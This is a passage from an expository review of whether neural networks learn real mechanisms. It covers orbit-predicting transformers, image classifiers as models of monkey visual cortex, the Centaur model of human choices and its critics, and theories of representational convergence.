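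One untrained network accounts for much of this. It distinguished almost all inputs, including those in the same state, so 1 − D-IB was close to zero and the ratio was very large. But the transformer has the same problem. Pre-training raised its accuracy at predicting whether black or white had more pieces from 75% to 96%, while lowering its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. The probe shows that these networks don't reliably sort inputs by board, but it doesn't show that this harms them on new tasks.

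### Unrelated bins and growing errors

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to how the earlier transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins began with its own random embedding, so two neighbouring bins, about two million kilometres apart, started out as unrelated as two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours.

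Liu and colleagues tested how well the transformer released by Vafa's group had learned a map of space by fitting a linear probe to its embeddings. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.86, whereas a good map would have given a value close to 1. When they used these embeddings to plot a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

They then varied the number of bins in small networks trained on sine waves, and found that

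$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep a map of the same quality. The formula comes from at most 1,024 bins, and the benefit of more data shrank at larger scales. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, reducing the bins to 128 helped far more than changing the size of the embeddings.

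The transformer with the poor map still predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have represented them precisely in some form. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a poor map a "deal breaker" for world models. They acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear, in which case a linear probe would miss it.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because nearby points have nearby numbers from the start. But a network that generates an orbit uses each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors grow. Liu and colleagues gave a network the first 50 points of a simulated orbit and had it generate the next 50. Its first predictions were good, but later ones often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They remedied this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong positions.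 With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than bins at every size of dataset. Without noise, bins could give lower errors when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa's group preferred them.

A generated orbit can also keep roughly the right radius while the motion along it is wrong. In *Physics 2* (Liu, 2026), a transformer trained on circular motion followed the correct path at first, but later the object jumped around while staying close to the circle.

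### Ellipses from a hundred positions, forces from two

Fixing the coordinates did not by itself produce a Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the context length, the number of earlier positions a network can use. Newton's laws need only the two most recent positions if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_i$$

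The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the acceleration $\vec a_i$, which is the force per unit mass. For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star whose pull at that distance is also 1. In a time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20) next, but the pull shifts it towards the star by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.98, 0.20), which is on the circle.

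A network with a long context could instead fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve. To distinguish these methods, Liu and colleagues trained networks with contexts of 2 and 100 positions and fitted linear probes to their hidden layers. They trained one set of probes to predict the dimensions of the ellipse and a vector that gives its direction and elongation, and the other to predict the size and components of the force. The table gives approximate $R^2$ values from the best layer for each quantity.

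| | Context of 100 | Context of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Contexts between 2 and 100 gave intermediate results. Predictions were more accurate with longer contexts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method's greater resistance to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one Liu and colleagues call Keplerian.

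The probes are weaker evidence about mechanism than these $R^2$ values suggest. By the formula above, the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. Any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two therefore contains all three positions, and a linear probe may be able to combine them into the force even if the network never calculates it.

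The two descriptions also contain much the same information. For a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force. In these simulations the star's mass never changed, so the force depended on position alone. The probes show which quantities are easy to read from each network, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is fairly clear. But Liu and colleagues did not intervene on these activations or repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier transformer had failed.

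Their result may not hold for the original data either. They used a single short time step, whereas half of Vafa's sequences had six months between positions. The Earth travels halfway around the sun in that time, so a straight line through its last two positions is a poor predictor of the next one.

### A partial retest

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) seems to be the closest to a replication so far. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained a transformer about the same size as Vafa's, also with 7,000 bins, but used 100,000 single-planet systems instead of 10 million. Some versions had an additional training goal, such as predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit.

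With the angular momentum goal, the average squared error of the generated orbits across five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14. Much of the difference came from one very bad run without the goal, and the medians were 0.18 without it and 0.13 with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the direction of the predicted forces with a cosine, which is 1 when a predicted force points in the correct direction and 0 when it is at a right angle to that direction. The average cosine was 0.29 both with and without the goal, so the networks that predicted orbits better did not predict the direction of forces any better.

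The version that did best on forces used positions relative to the star and a training objective that encouraged consistent changes over time. Its cosine similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer, but this comparison comes from a single training run. Christou and colleagues also froze the weights of four versions and trained only a linear readout of the acceleration. The readout's error was about 99% of the error from always predicting zero.

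These results agree with Vafa's finding that a model can predict orbits accurately but forces poorly. Christou and colleagues kept the full context, so their results don't test the explanation based on context length. They also used much less data, so a poor result here doesn't show what the original transformer would do.

### Data, architecture and language models

Some data fit two different laws equally well. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. On a circular orbit the distance never changes, so both forces can produce identical motion, and no number of circular orbits would show which one is acting. At twice the distance, gravity would be a quarter as strong and the spring force twice as strong.

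Vafa's data, however, were sufficient to rule out a spring force. The orbits had an average eccentricity (departure from a circle) of about 0.22. On such an orbit, gravity is about 2.5 times as strong at the closest point as at the farthest, while a spring force would be weaker at the closest point. But the transformer could still predict the next position without representing the force in a way that fine-tuning could use.

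Liu's experiments suggest that the architecture influences which method a network learns, as the choice of attention did for modular addition. With a context of only two positions, a network can't fit a curve to a long history. This restriction is a much weaker hint than building in Newton's law, but it still favors a Newtonian method. The researchers chose two because they knew that Newton's laws need two positions, and they also knew which forces to look for. Someone studying an unknown system would know neither of these things.

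The two studies also don't show whether large language models have world models. The transformers in them were trained only on coordinates, whereas language models are also trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the positions from five solar systems with ten force values per system, and asked it to fill in the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, which shows that the models mostly failed to work out the rule behind unlabelled numbers, but not that they couldn't apply Newton's law if asked. Vafa and colleagues also didn't fine-tune these models or inspect their internals.

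Liu and colleagues did not test language models, and their remedy would not transfer directly to them. A planet's next position depends only on its current state, but the meaning of a word can depend on something many pages earlier. A language model limited to two tokens of context could not follow a sentence.

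## Networks that predict human vision and human choices

Vafa and colleagues could check the forces their transformer predicted against Newton's law. Researchers have no such law to check against when a network predicts how a monkey's neurons will respond to a photograph, or which key a volunteer will press. Because they don't know the true mechanism, they have to decide what good predictions are worth on their own.

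### Image classifiers as models of the brain

Visual information in the primate brain passes through a series of areas. One of the last, the inferotemporal cortex (IT), contains neurons that respond to complex things such as faces. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) traces the use of image classifiers as models of IT to work by Yamins and colleagues about a year after AlexNet. Yamins's group found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as IT neurons did.

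The networks predicted the neurons' responses better than earlier models that neuroscientists had tuned by hand, although they had not been trained on brain recordings. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Many researchers took this as evidence that IT exists largely to recognise objects, and that a task this hard can be done in only a few ways. If so, engineers competing on ImageNet would produce increasingly good models of the brain without trying to. Later work made this interpretation less certain, because networks that learned from unlabelled pictures also predicted the responses well.

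### How a brain-prediction score works

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from primates. An experimenter shows a set of pictures to a monkey and records how strongly each neuron fires. The same pictures go through the network, and the experimenter records the activations in one layer. A regression then predicts each neuron from those activations:

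$$\hat r_n(x) = b_n + \sum_j w_{nj}\, a_j(x)$$

Here $\hat r_n(x)$ is the predicted response of neuron $n$ to picture $x$, $a_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, and the regression fits $b_n$ and the weights $w_{nj}$ to part of the data. A layer can have far more units than there are pictures, so the method first compresses the activations into a smaller number of combinations.

To score the network, the experimenter calculates the correlation between each neuron's predicted and real responses to pictures left out of the fitting. A neuron's responses to the same picture vary, so the experimenter divides the correlation by the neuron's noise ceiling, the highest correlation this variation allows. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives 0.5. The network's score is the median of these results across all the neurons, for the layer that does best.

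A network can therefore score well without any unit that behaves like a neuron in the brain, because the regression can combine units. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a face, and a network has units for the colour and texture of skin but none for the outline. In ordinary photographs these features occur together, so a weighted sum of the colour and texture units will predict the neuron's response. The prediction would fail on a line drawing of a face, but this won't lower the score if the test contains no drawings.

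### More accurate classifiers, worse predictions

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, checked whether the early trend had continued. They looked at how well 104 networks on the Brain-Score website predicted three sets of IT recordings. On all three, the predictions had become worse as networks became more accurate on ImageNet.

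They then tested 135 networks on another set of recordings, from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but saw each one many times in different positions. This showed which parts of a photograph made the neurons fire. The same trade-off appeared in both monkeys, and it affected convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained on extra data, trained without labels, or trained to resist misleading inputs.

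ResNetv2-152x4 classified 84.9% of ImageNet correctly and ConvNext tiny 74.3%, yet they predicted the neurons equally well. In this pair, the extra ten points of accuracy neither helped nor hurt prediction. The evidence for a decline in prediction at higher accuracy is that the best predictor among the most accurate networks did worse than the best among the moderately accurate ones. Average networks could follow a different trend.

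The 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues reports the same reversal on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network has to match | Where the match was best |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score | Responses of IT neurons to whole pictures | At about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, with half of the variation explained |
| Mapped recordings | Responses of IT neurons to each part of a picture | At the accuracy of TResNet, a classifier designed to run fast |
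| ClickMe | The parts of a picture that people consider important | In a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading inputs, with half of the variation explained |

For the mapped recordings, the researchers used hundreds of networks from a public library. They compared the networks with people on a corrected version of ImageNet, using human accuracy scores that other researchers had spent a year collecting. They found that 111 of the networks (30%) were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

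ClickMe is an online game in which people teach a network to recognise an object by highlighting the parts that identify it. The researchers compared these highlights with the networks' saliency maps.

They also found that, among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data each went with a better match to the neurons. Among the more accurate networks, nothing they examined made a difference, including the number of layers, the amount of data and the choice between convolution and transformer.

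It is less certain how far this generalises, because the mapped recordings come from areas selected for their response to faces, and 14 photographs per monkey is a small sample of what an animal sees. Networks have also become more like people on some measures. Linsley and colleagues cite studies in which the pattern of a network's mistakes became more human as its accuracy rose, and several of the newer networks that Burgert's group tested on scrambled pictures were closer to people than older ones. Apparently a network's mistakes can become more human while its activations become less useful for predicting neurons. Similarity to human vision therefore depends on what is measured, and anyone claiming that networks are becoming more or less similar to it needs to specify the measurement.

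### Training a network to look where people look

The maps suggested a reason for the decline. IT neurons fired for faces, for other objects and for things that usually accompany faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted those neurons responded strongly to the background. Some vision transformers also relied on watermarks.

If the choice of features is the problem, then training a network to use the features people use should fix it. In their 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues tested this with a method called the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the loss. Leaving out the usual penalty on large weights, the loss becomes

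$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \left\lVert P_i(g(x)) - P_i(\phi(x)) \right\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $g(x)$ is the network's own map of important pixels for picture $x$, $\phi(x)$ is the human map from ClickMe, and $P_i$ blurs both maps to the $i$-th level of detail. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count. A network now pays a price for correctly recognising a fish by the hands of the angler holding it, if people pointed to the fish.

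The researchers trained six existing architectures this way, using human maps for 200,000 pictures. The harmonised networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings. This result is stronger evidence than the trend across 135 networks, because the researchers changed the training deliberately and predicted the effect. It also suggests that the architectures were not the main obstacle, since all six were standard.

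ClickMe records what people think is important when they are teaching, but their visual systems might use something else. Still, its maps improved predictions of how neurons in monkeys respond, which suggests that the maps are related to vision. They aren't enough on their own, because a network trained to highlight the right pixels may still process those pixels differently from people. Linsley and colleagues want vision scientists to go further and train networks on the kind of data that animals learn from, instead of pictures from the internet.

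### Prediction or controlled experiments

Linsley's group accepts brain-prediction scores and reports that they are falling. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that even high scores are not evidence of mechanism.

They contrast controlled experiments with what they call prediction-based ones. A controlled experiment might compare how well people recognise photographs and line drawings of the same objects. A prediction-based experiment uses pictures that differ in many ways at once and gives the network one score for all of them. Brain-Score is prediction-based, even though some of its data came from controlled experiments. One of those experiments systematically varied the size, position and orientation of objects. In another, by Geirhos and colleagues, people and networks classified both photographs and drawings. Brain-Score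 averages over these conditions, which removes the information that the original experiments were designed to obtain.

A network can have a high average score while using the wrong features. Faces resemble one another in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses only colour and texture could predict neurons that respond to shape, as in the example of the face without an outline. Comparing two networks' scores doesn't help much either, since the networks usually differ in architecture, learning rule and training goal at once.

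Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost none of what psychologists have found about vision over more than a century, and that a plausible model of human object recognition would have to reproduce at least the main findings. They also question the approach's premise that evolution optimised the visual system for classifying objects.

The point about averaging is right, and Brain-Score's design does not fix the problem. It is easier to dispute the further conclusion that the networks are poor models. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists' models of vision mostly can't identify an object in a photograph. A theory that explains many laboratory effects but can't recognise objects also leaves out a core property of human vision. On this view, the networks and the theories fail in opposite ways, and it remains unclear which is the better starting point.

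The verdict also applies to networks as engineers currently train them. Training on Geirhos's repainted pictures made a ResNet-50 favour shape, and the harmonizer brought six architectures closer to IT. A network may therefore fail an experiment because of its training data rather than because it is the wrong kind of model. Bowers and colleagues could accept this, since they criticise current networks and want researchers to build ones that explain experimental results.

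Predicting neural responses sometimes does help researchers find a mechanism. Researchers trained networks from scratch to predict recordings from cells in the salamander retina. According to Linsley and colleagues, later study of the units inside these networks explained effects that had been poorly understood, such as how the retina anticipates the path of a moving object. The prediction score served only to identify a network worth studying. The same approach may be harder to apply to IT, because the retina is much simpler.

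The two kinds of study can also be combined. For example, a benchmark could report separate scores for drawings, photographs and each object size. The mapped recordings already provide similar detail, because they show whether a network and a neuron respond to the same part of a picture. A single score for the most accurate networks would have shown that there was a problem, but not that it was in the background.

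### Centaur

Psychologists have usually built a separate model for each kind of experiment. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many kinds of experiment with one network, called Centaur.

The researchers began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each experiment is written out in plain English. One describes a repeated choice between slot machines B and C, then lists each key the participant pressed and the points that followed. The training loss counted only the tokens that stood for a participant's choice, so the model learned to predict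 people's responses rather than the wording of the experiment. The researchers kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained small additions to most layers, which together came to 0.15% of the model's size.

They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the person actually made, and $N$ is the number of choices. Lower is better. Guessing between two options gives 0.69.

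Centaur learned from 90% of the participants and then predicted the choices of the other 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which means it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made. The psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 (57%), and Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58 (56%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

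The researchers also tried experiments that weren't in Psych-101. In a well-known planning task, participants choose a spaceship to reach planets where they look for treasure. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task with two slot machines, and another used logical reasoning questions, a subject they had deliberately kept out of the training data.

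| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The gap in the third row is large partly because the specialised model did only a little better than chance, since guessing among three options would give 1.10. Psych-101 also contains tasks with two slot machines and with more than three, so adding a third machine is a fairly small change. The magic carpets are a better test of whether Centaur had learned something beyond the wording, although it had seen the underlying task.

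In all these tests, the model receives a person's earlier choices and predicts the next one. Binz and colleagues also fed Centaur its own choices instead of a person's, which they regard as a much stronger test. In one slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task, some people mostly repeat whatever earned a reward last time, while others use what they know about where each ship goes. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture of strategies.

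Like the participants in another experiment, Centaur could predict how people would play simple economic games (64% correct) but not how an artificial player would (35%). *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that a system like Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. The 35% result doesn't rule this out, because Centaur was trained on human behaviour. To find out whether the same method would work equally well on non-human behaviour, somebody would have to train a model on such behaviour.

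### A memory for 256 digits

Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Science*, describes tests that Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran on Centaur. In a short-term memory test, the model recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond, which no person could do.

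The memory result is not surprising, because Centaur is a transformer and can attend to every earlier token in its prompt, including the digits it has to repeat. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, and Centaur predicted the participants' responses in it better than the specialised model did. Centaur may have learned how people tend to respond to lists of ordinary length without acquiring a memory limit of its own.

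Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. That includes this one, even if 256 digits is far outside the training data, where a model can reasonably fail. A person given 256 digits would forget most of them for the same reason that people forget some of the digits in a list of twelve. A model with that limitation built in would also have forgotten most of the longer list.

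Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside. *Centaur: A model without a theory* sets out the objection more fully, arguing that Centaur never faced severe tests, meaning checks on the particular effects that psychologists use to decide between theories. Even if Centaur passed them, the paper adds, it would still be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind.

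The brain data don't close this gap. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in 94 people doing the planning task, with either magic carpets or an abstract story instead of spaceships. They interpret this as closer alignment with the brain. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that a model and a person facing the same task will share some structure whatever process each uses. They report that models without Centaur's fine-tuning could also align closely with brain recordings.

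Da Pelo and colleagues did the same for behaviour. They gave other language models a description of the task to consult, without training them on it, and these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. A good fit on this task is therefore not hard to achieve, so it is weak evidence about how people do the task. Centaur could still work the way people do, since the other models might too.

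### Predicting choices without the task

Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models to regularities in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat those models when the prompt contained no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than them when the researchers removed the history of choices.

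An invented participant shows how far history alone can go. Suppose she repeats her previous choice 80% of the time, whatever the machines pay. A rule that gives 80% to a repeat and 20% to a switch would score

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

which is better than the average of 0.56 for the specialised models, though the rule knows nothing about slot machines. A specialised model that ignores such habits would lose to it, even if it described her reasoning about the payoffs correctly.

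*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), from researchers at Zhejiang University, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They altered the prompt in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened on each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

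Without instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When it was given only the participants' choices, it beat them on two. When it was told to answer J, it still predicted the participants' real choices, again beating the specialised models on all four tasks. The researchers concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

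The third test is less damaging than it first appears. Centaur is meant to predict which key a particular person will press next. If a participant is instructed to press J but the transcript shows her pressing other keys for fifty trials, the best prediction is that she will keep ignoring the instruction.

The test is more relevant to another use of Centaur, trying out an experiment before running it on people. A researcher who rewrites the instructions wants to know how people's behaviour will change, but in the test the rewritten instructions affected Centaur much less than they should affect a person starting the experiment from the beginning.

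Repeating a choice is a real human habit, so predicting it is legitimate, unlike an X-ray classifier's use of the hospital's marker. But the results undermine the claim that a model that beats the specialised models better explains how people perform the task, because some of the improvement comes from predicting habits that those models were never meant to describe.

In all four tasks, Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered version. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) helps to interpret this by dividing a prompt into four sources of information: the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the choice history. It then separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger one is that the history already contains everything useful for predicting the next choice, or in symbols

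$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t}$$

where $C_{t+1}$ is the next choice, $C_{1:t}$ are the choices so far, and $I$, $S$ and $F$ are the instructions, stimuli and feedback. The weaker claim is that the model uses the regular layout of the text to find the choices, without using what the sentences mean.

Centaur performed worse when its prompts contained only the choices. If the stronger claim were true, it should have performed just as well, so the result counts against that claim for those four tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Centaur was trained only on complete prompts and the unfamiliar format could explain part of the drop, as the Zhejiang researchers mention. A fairer test would train a separate model on each kind of incomplete prompt.

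Live Science asked the Centaur team about the Zhejiang study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply when it published the article. In The New York Times (2025), Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, said the goal was understanding, not prediction, and Olivia Guest called prediction a red herring in this context. Marcel Binz, of the Centaur team, agreed that the model does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for other people's theories.

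### What a predictor can offer psychology

A benchmark of this kind can help psychologists see whether a theory is incomplete. Suppose a psychologist's theory predicts choices with an NLL of 0.56. From that score alone, she can't tell whether the remaining error comes from randomness in people or from something her theory leaves out. If Centaur scores 0.44 on the same choices, at least part of the error was avoidable.

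Centaur's score is a lower bound on how well these choices can be predicted, since a better model might score higher. It can also serve as an estimate of the upper limit, and the estimate improves as models do. The estimate does not depend on Centaur working as people do, and a lookup table with the same score would give an equally good one.

The choice-history results complicate the comparison, because the gap between 0.56 and 0.44 may come from a habit of pressing the same key. If so, the gap doesn't count against a theory of how people weigh payoffs, which wasn't meant to explain that habit. The psychologist needs to know which choices Centaur predicts that her theory doesn't.

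Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and prompted it to explain the participants' behaviour. Its proposed explanation was that participants counted positive ratings and consulted the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this rule did better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. AIC rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

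The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In one, the first product had positive ratings from the best and worst experts, and the second had positive ratings from everyone except the best. The rule favors the second product, which had three positive ratings to the first's two, but people picked the first. In all the cases, people sided with a better expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

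The result is a short description of a strategy that a person could follow, and it makes predictions about new sets of ratings. Centaur helped researchers find where to look for this strategy. Having a trained predictor was useful because fewer than 100 people took part in the experiment, too few to train a good one from scratch. People may not actually average the two heuristics, since a different rule could fit equally well. A controlled experiment that varied the experts' reliability could distinguish between the rules.

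Predictive networks have similar uses in neuroscience. Linsley and colleagues describe networks trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that have let researchers control neurons precisely and study how an object's surroundings affect the response to it. The harmonised networks also produce pictures of the features predicted to activate particular IT neurons. An experimenter can show a monkey those pictures and see whether the neurons fire.

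Some researchers now use Centaur in place of volunteers for part of the work. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments in which Centaur simulated 25 participants, each making about 96 choices. Theories built from the simulated results were then tested on ten experiments with real people, and the paper's subtitle states that such theories can generalise to humans. Testing against human data is the right kind of check because it doesn't depend on Centaur working like a person internally. Relying on the method for memory experiments would be risky, because Centaur can recall 256 digits and its results would lead the agents to a theory that doesn't describe people.

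*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) combines a small set of mechanisms that psychologists had already established into a single model, CORE, and fits it to many experiments together instead of testing each mechanism in its own experiment. According to the paper, the model accounts for a surprisingly broad range of behaviour. Fitting one set of mechanisms to many experiments is harder than fitting each experiment separately, so success is better evidence for those mechanisms than a good fit to any one task. It is not proof, because another set might fit as well. Because the parts of CORE have names and known effects, a psychologist who doubts one of them can design an experiment in which it predicts something the others don't.

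## Whether behaviour can settle which mechanism a network uses

A model like CORE should have fewer possible rivals as the experiments become more demanding. If a task is hard enough, perhaps only a few mechanisms can perform it, and good performance would then reveal a lot about the mechanism.

### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

Two systems that succeed at a harder task are more likely to resemble each other, because fewer systems can do it. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can also sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Similarly, fins evolved separately in several lineages but are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

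Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. Experimenters usually simplify a task to make it easier to study, but a simpler task allows solutions that have little in common. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend starting with a difficult, realistic task. Modular addition supports their warning, since it is a simple task and networks learned both the clock and the pizza algorithms for it.

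A harder test can only eliminate methods that give a wrong answer somewhere. For the sum of the numbers from 1 to $n$, testing past $n$ = 100 eliminates the stored table, but the loop and the formula both still give the right answer. To separate them, we would have to restrict something else, such as running time. Cao and Yamins suggest restricting networks in a similar way, by making them just large enough for the task.

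Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. A feature of the brain might also be an accident of evolutionary history, in which case there is no reason to expect a network trained on the same task to share it. The evidence from vision is mixed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they predicted the responses of monkey neurons better, but only up to a point. Cao and Yamins could reply that ImageNet isn't quite the task that brains evolved to do. That may be right, but if any mismatch between network and brain can be attributed to a difference in tasks, the principle is very hard to test.

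### From the last layer to the first

Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), using two kinds of similarity between networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula converts one network's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from order and scale. Many neuroscientists test only for weak alignment, which would seem to leave open what individual units do.

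The nonlinear step after each layer removes much of this freedom. Suppose network A has two units with values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and network B has units with values $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The layers are weakly aligned, since we can calculate either pair from the other. Both networks then apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

| $(z_1, z_2)$ | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
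| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A still distinguishes the two inputs and B doesn't, so no formula can recover A's values from B's. If the next layers are also weakly aligned, and both units affect them, the units can't have been mixed in this way. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment in two adjacent layers forces a one-to-one match between the units that the task uses. At least $m/d$ of a layer's units match, where $m$ is the smallest number of units the task requires in that layer and $d$ is the total number in the layer. If a task needs 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 of the 100 match. A harder task needs more units, which raises the minimum share that must match.

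A second theorem shows that if two networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, weak alignment in the last layer alone implies strong alignment in every earlier layer. The exceptions require special combinations of weights that would almost never occur at random. For minimal networks, this nearly means that the outputs determine the mechanism.

Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work whether real networks are minimal and whether training steers them towards the exceptions. The two networks that draw the same skull have effectively identical outputs but very different internals, so presumably at least one of the conditions fails for them. The theory only partly covers transformers. The units or heads in the attention and MLP components must match, but the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output, need not. The theorems also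 compare networks built from similar layers, so they don't help establish whether a brain or a network is built that way.

### Do representations converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their representations (the lists of activations they produce for inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. Pictures and sentences are both products of the same world, so a good model of either should reflect that world. The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

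To measure alignment, they check which items each network treats as similar:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(x_i)\cap N_g(x_i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_f(x_i)$ is the set of $k$ items that network $f$ represents most like item $x_i$, and $N_g(x_i)$ is the corresponding set for network $g$. If $k = 5$ and the two sets for a photograph of a beach have three photographs in common, that photograph contributes 3/5, or 0.6, to the average.

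Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that solved more tasks from a benchmark of varied visual problems represented images more similarly to one another, while weaker models differed in many ways. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar. They explain the trend partly by contravariance, the idea that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few.

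Earlier work by Lenc and Vedaldi gives more direct evidence. In 2015 they joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. The combined network still performed well, even when one of the original networks had been trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. So the second network could use what the first had computed, although the trained connection may account for some of the performance.

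Several papers from 2026 question how much this convergence means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights using CKA, a different measure of similarity on which 1 means identical structure. Trained models scored 0.612 and models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared transformer design, and training made the models less alike on this measure. The paper concludes that language models share a representation of their inputs but differ in how they reason with it. The result shows that a high similarity score should be compared with the score for untrained models. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since models could start out alike, diverge early in training and move closer again as they improve.

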